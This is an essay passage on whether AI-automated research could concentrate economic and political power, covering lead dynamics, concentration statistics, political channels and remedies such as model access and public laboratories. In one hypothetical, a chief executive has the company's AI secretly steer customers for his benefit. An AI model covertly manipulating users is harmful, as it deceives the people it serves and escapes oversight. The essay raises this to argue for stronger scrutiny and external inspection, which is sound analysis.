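Several companies are close enough to overtake one another. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 put it ahead until Anthropic's own speed-up put Anthropic ahead. If being ahead made it much easier to get further ahead, OpenAI should have kept its lead. But people still did most of the research in 2024, so this history is weak evidence about a leader whose AI does most of its research.

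Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best commercial models. As long as that holds, a company that keeps its best system private has only a limited time before outsiders can download something about as good, though they would still need the computers to run it.

Competitors can also use distillation, which means training their own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This costs much less than working out how to produce such good answers independently, and US officials have accused Chinese companies of doing it on a large scale. But distillation requires access to the stronger model. If a company uses a model only for its own research and publishes the finished discoveries, competitors might see a new molecule, for example, but none of the millions of steps that led to it.

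The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has also fallen. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small language models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer using only public methods and data in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the computing power that the same result took in 2019, which is equivalent to halving the requirement every 13 months.

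The leading companies also have private data and methods, so they may have improved faster. The study also used easy tests and at most 10¹⁹ training operations, a tiny amount by commercial standards. It shows that a lot of progress spreads through public knowledge, but not that this knowledge is enough to catch up with the leaders.

Newcomers can also rent laboratories, as OpenAI did from Ginkgo. The government's October science plans included money for autonomous laboratories, which could give small research groups another option if they can get time in them.

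### Would a lead compound or leak away?

A company whose AI improves its own successors might extend its lead every year, but competitors copy part of what it learns. Suppose the company starts six months ahead. Each year, its better AI extends the lead by 30 percent, and competitors then copy enough to close 40 percent of the gap. The lead falls to 4.7 months after one year and 2.2 months after four. If secrecy limits competitors to closing 10 percent of the gap, the lead grows to 7 months after one year and 11 months after four.

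These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The real rates probably depend on whether a company's progress comes from ideas, which competitors can copy, or from computers, which they have to buy.

Kaplan, giving Anthropic's view, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that more efficient training lets a model reach a higher level with the same computing power or less, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

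Computing power still matters because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Kaplan called it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Employees who change jobs can take ideas with them, but the data center that tested those ideas stays with its owner. A company with more computing power may therefore keep finding new algorithms even as its old ones spread to competitors.

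Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that makes this more precise. It assumes that the rate of progress in AI software is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labor, whether human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. If AI makes labor four times as productive and computing power stays the same, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. A competitor with half the leader's computing power would need about 1.8 times as much labor to keep up.

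Tadepalli argues that once AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for this lowers AI's share of the company's acceleration from METR's estimate of 80 percent to less than 50 percent. If that is right, good AI researchers alone will not produce a runaway lead, because the leader will also have to keep buying chips, which a rich competitor can buy too.

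Copying an idea may also help small companies less than large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithms bring little benefit in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵, so a start-up training at the smaller scale could copy it perfectly and gain little. Patel and Han's experiments used less than a millionth of the computing power in Davidson's larger case, so they could easily have missed advances of this kind.

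The most likely result for now is a small group of leading companies that can copy one another, with everyone else some way behind. Such a group would preserve some of the benefits of competition, but fewer if the companies trained similar models and funded similar research.

Safety agreements could affect the size of the group of leading companies. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that companies agree on common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. The leader would reach each limit first and have to wait, giving the others time to catch up. But a small newcomer might find the required safety work harder to afford than an established company would. A leader could also keep improving its models through reinforcement learning while it waited, since prediction scores don't measure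 those improvements.

### What the concentration figures measure

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig collected evidence that American business was becoming more concentrated well before automated research. In retail, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the top four firms' share of an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

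They connect these trends with information technology. From 1987, Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, so central managers could see what each store was selling and decide what it should stock. Firms that invest more in information technology have tended to grow larger, mostly in sales rather than staff. Heavy spending on software also predicts later gains in market share.

This is reasonable evidence that computers help large firms coordinate, but weak evidence about discovery, because Walmart used its network to move known products to the right shelves. A firm can sell a large share of the country's groceries without inventing anything, and a small biotechnology company can discover a drug that a large one sells.

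National concentration figures can also make customers' choices look narrower than they are. Suppose ten towns each have one shop, all the same size and separately owned. The four largest firms have 40 percent of national sales, and every shopper has one place to go. If four chains replace these shops and each opens a branch in every town, the top four have 100 percent of national sales, but every shopper has four places to go. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research that attributes most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 to retailers expanding into new areas, so part of that rise may likewise have given shoppers more choice.

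Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the ten largest US companies now make up about 38 percent of the stock market's value, twice their share in 2010. Share prices reflect what investors expect these companies to earn, so the increase could be an early sign of economic power from AI, or investors could be overestimating future profits. They warn that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

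A better test would measure what share of new drugs, materials and industrial processes comes from the few companies with the best AI, and whether that share is rising. In medicine that share would start near zero, since no AI-discovered drug had full US approval by October 2026. Researchers could also track who owns the computing power used for research, which might reveal concentration years before it appeared in sales.

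The ability to run the most advanced research systems appears to be concentrated in a few companies, but there is little evidence yet that their discoveries have given them power over other industries.

### How economic power becomes political

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways in which economic concentration could lead to political concentration. The most familiar is lobbying. Suppose a rule would bring one company $10 billion and cost 330 million Americans the same amount in total. Each American loses about $30, so hardly anyone will campaign against the rule, while the company can afford to spend heavily supporting it.

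AI companies also influence what people read, because their systems increasingly answer questions, summarize the news and choose what people see. A company that dominated research might therefore shape how voters hear about its discoveries and the rules that apply to them.

The slowest effect would come through education. If AI makes some kinds of learning less profitable, people may invest less in them. More educated people tend to participate more in democracy, so a less educated public might be worse at holding powerful organizations to account. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as an open question, and people might respond to AI by studying other things.

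Control of discovery would also bring a more direct kind of power. A government that got its new medicines and weapons from one company would struggle to enforce a law against that company, because it could not replace what the company supplied. If the state controlled discovery instead, scientists who criticized it could lose access to the only laboratories. The Genesis order calls for vetting everyone who uses its platform. That makes sense for security, but a sole controller could use the same procedure to exclude people for other reasons.

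Automation could also remove people inside an organization who might object. Today a company needs many researchers and engineers to build a leading AI system, and any of them can question a decision, refuse to carry it out or tell a journalist. If AI does their work, a few executives may be able to make important changes that hardly anyone else understands.

Suppose a chief executive wants the company's AI to secretly steer customers toward decisions that benefit him. If 500 employees would see the change and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99 percent. With 20 employees, it is 18 percent. Real employees influence one another, so the first figure is too optimistic, but a large staff is still harder to deceive or intimidate than a small one.

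Economic power can become concentrated without anyone planning a takeover. AI labor may be cheaper than human researchers, and waiting for people to review its work may slow a company down. A company that kept its staff for oversight could fall behind one that did not. An organization with few essential employees would also be easier for a government, or a faction within the company, to seize.

Automation does not necessarily have this effect. It might make each remaining researcher so productive that companies hire more of them, at least for a while. A company could also use cheap AI labor to audit its decisions and explain them to outsiders. But the executives would normally choose the auditing system and its instructions, so the system could not fully replace employees who have their own minds and careers.

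Outside inspectors might replace some of the lost scrutiny. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organizations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that legislation provide for evaluators with employee-like access, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Inspectors who reported to a regulator, instead of publishing their findings as METR did, could share all their evidence without revealing trade secrets to competitors. They would be a stronger check if a law prevented the company from ending the arrangement whenever it liked.

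### Keeping the benefits of pooling

Measures against concentration could also end the pooling of data and equipment, which saves rivals from repeating one another's work. But organizations can share without a common owner, as in the Genesis Mission, where many separate organizations are supposed to use the same data and computers while leading their own projects. A common owner could probably share more quickly because it would not have to negotiate with competitors. That speed might matter a lot for a disease with very few patients, but it is a weak reason to put a whole field under one controller.

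Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 2023 essay on AI and centralized control by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has argued for regulation that supports decentralization. People who share Hayek's distrust of planners often distrust regulators too. But Acemoglu's position makes sense if the planner might be a private company, because an unregulated market could then lead to the central direction that Hayek opposed.

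Governments have several tools, and they affect different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it would change | What a dominant AI company could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Others could use the same research systems | Its computing power and, without a strict deadline, first use of each model |
| Licensing of results | Others could build on its existing discoveries | The system that makes the next discoveries |
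| Merger control | It could not buy promising competitors | Whatever it built itself |
| Public laboratories | Others could test ideas without using its equipment | Its best models and private data |

Access to research models would do the most to help other people make discoveries. A rule could require a company to sell its research models on equal terms soon after it starts using them. A regulator would need to supervise the price, because otherwise the company could charge competitors so much that access was worthless. Some models may also help people make weapons or break into computers, so a government might allow only approved users, which would give whoever approved them considerable power over research.

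Licensing is easier to enforce because a regulator can point to a particular patent. Bell's case suggests that compulsory licenses would help most where the controller doesn't also own the customers. They would do little about discoveries the controller kept secret.

Merger control works best early, when a regulator can stop an AI company from buying a leading drug developer or the only large robot laboratory in a field before the two become hard to separate. But the company could instead build its own drug unit, as Alphabet did, or sign exclusive contracts that have much the same effect as a merger, so regulators would have to look at those contracts too.

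Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss rules on data. Letting customers move their data to another supplier would make it easier for them to leave a dominant company. Privacy rules can prevent one company from collecting everything, though they could also stop hospitals from pooling records for research. Social wealth funds or universal dividends would spread the income from AI more widely but leave the same people deciding what to discover.

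Public laboratories would help scientists who have good ideas but no robots to test them. They would be most useful in fields where equipment is expensive and experiments are slow, since access to a model alone is not enough. But if one ministry ran all the laboratories and decided who could use them, it might gain the concentrated control that the policy was meant to prevent. A government could reduce that risk by giving the laboratories separate budgets and reserving some laboratory time for projects that its experts had rejected.
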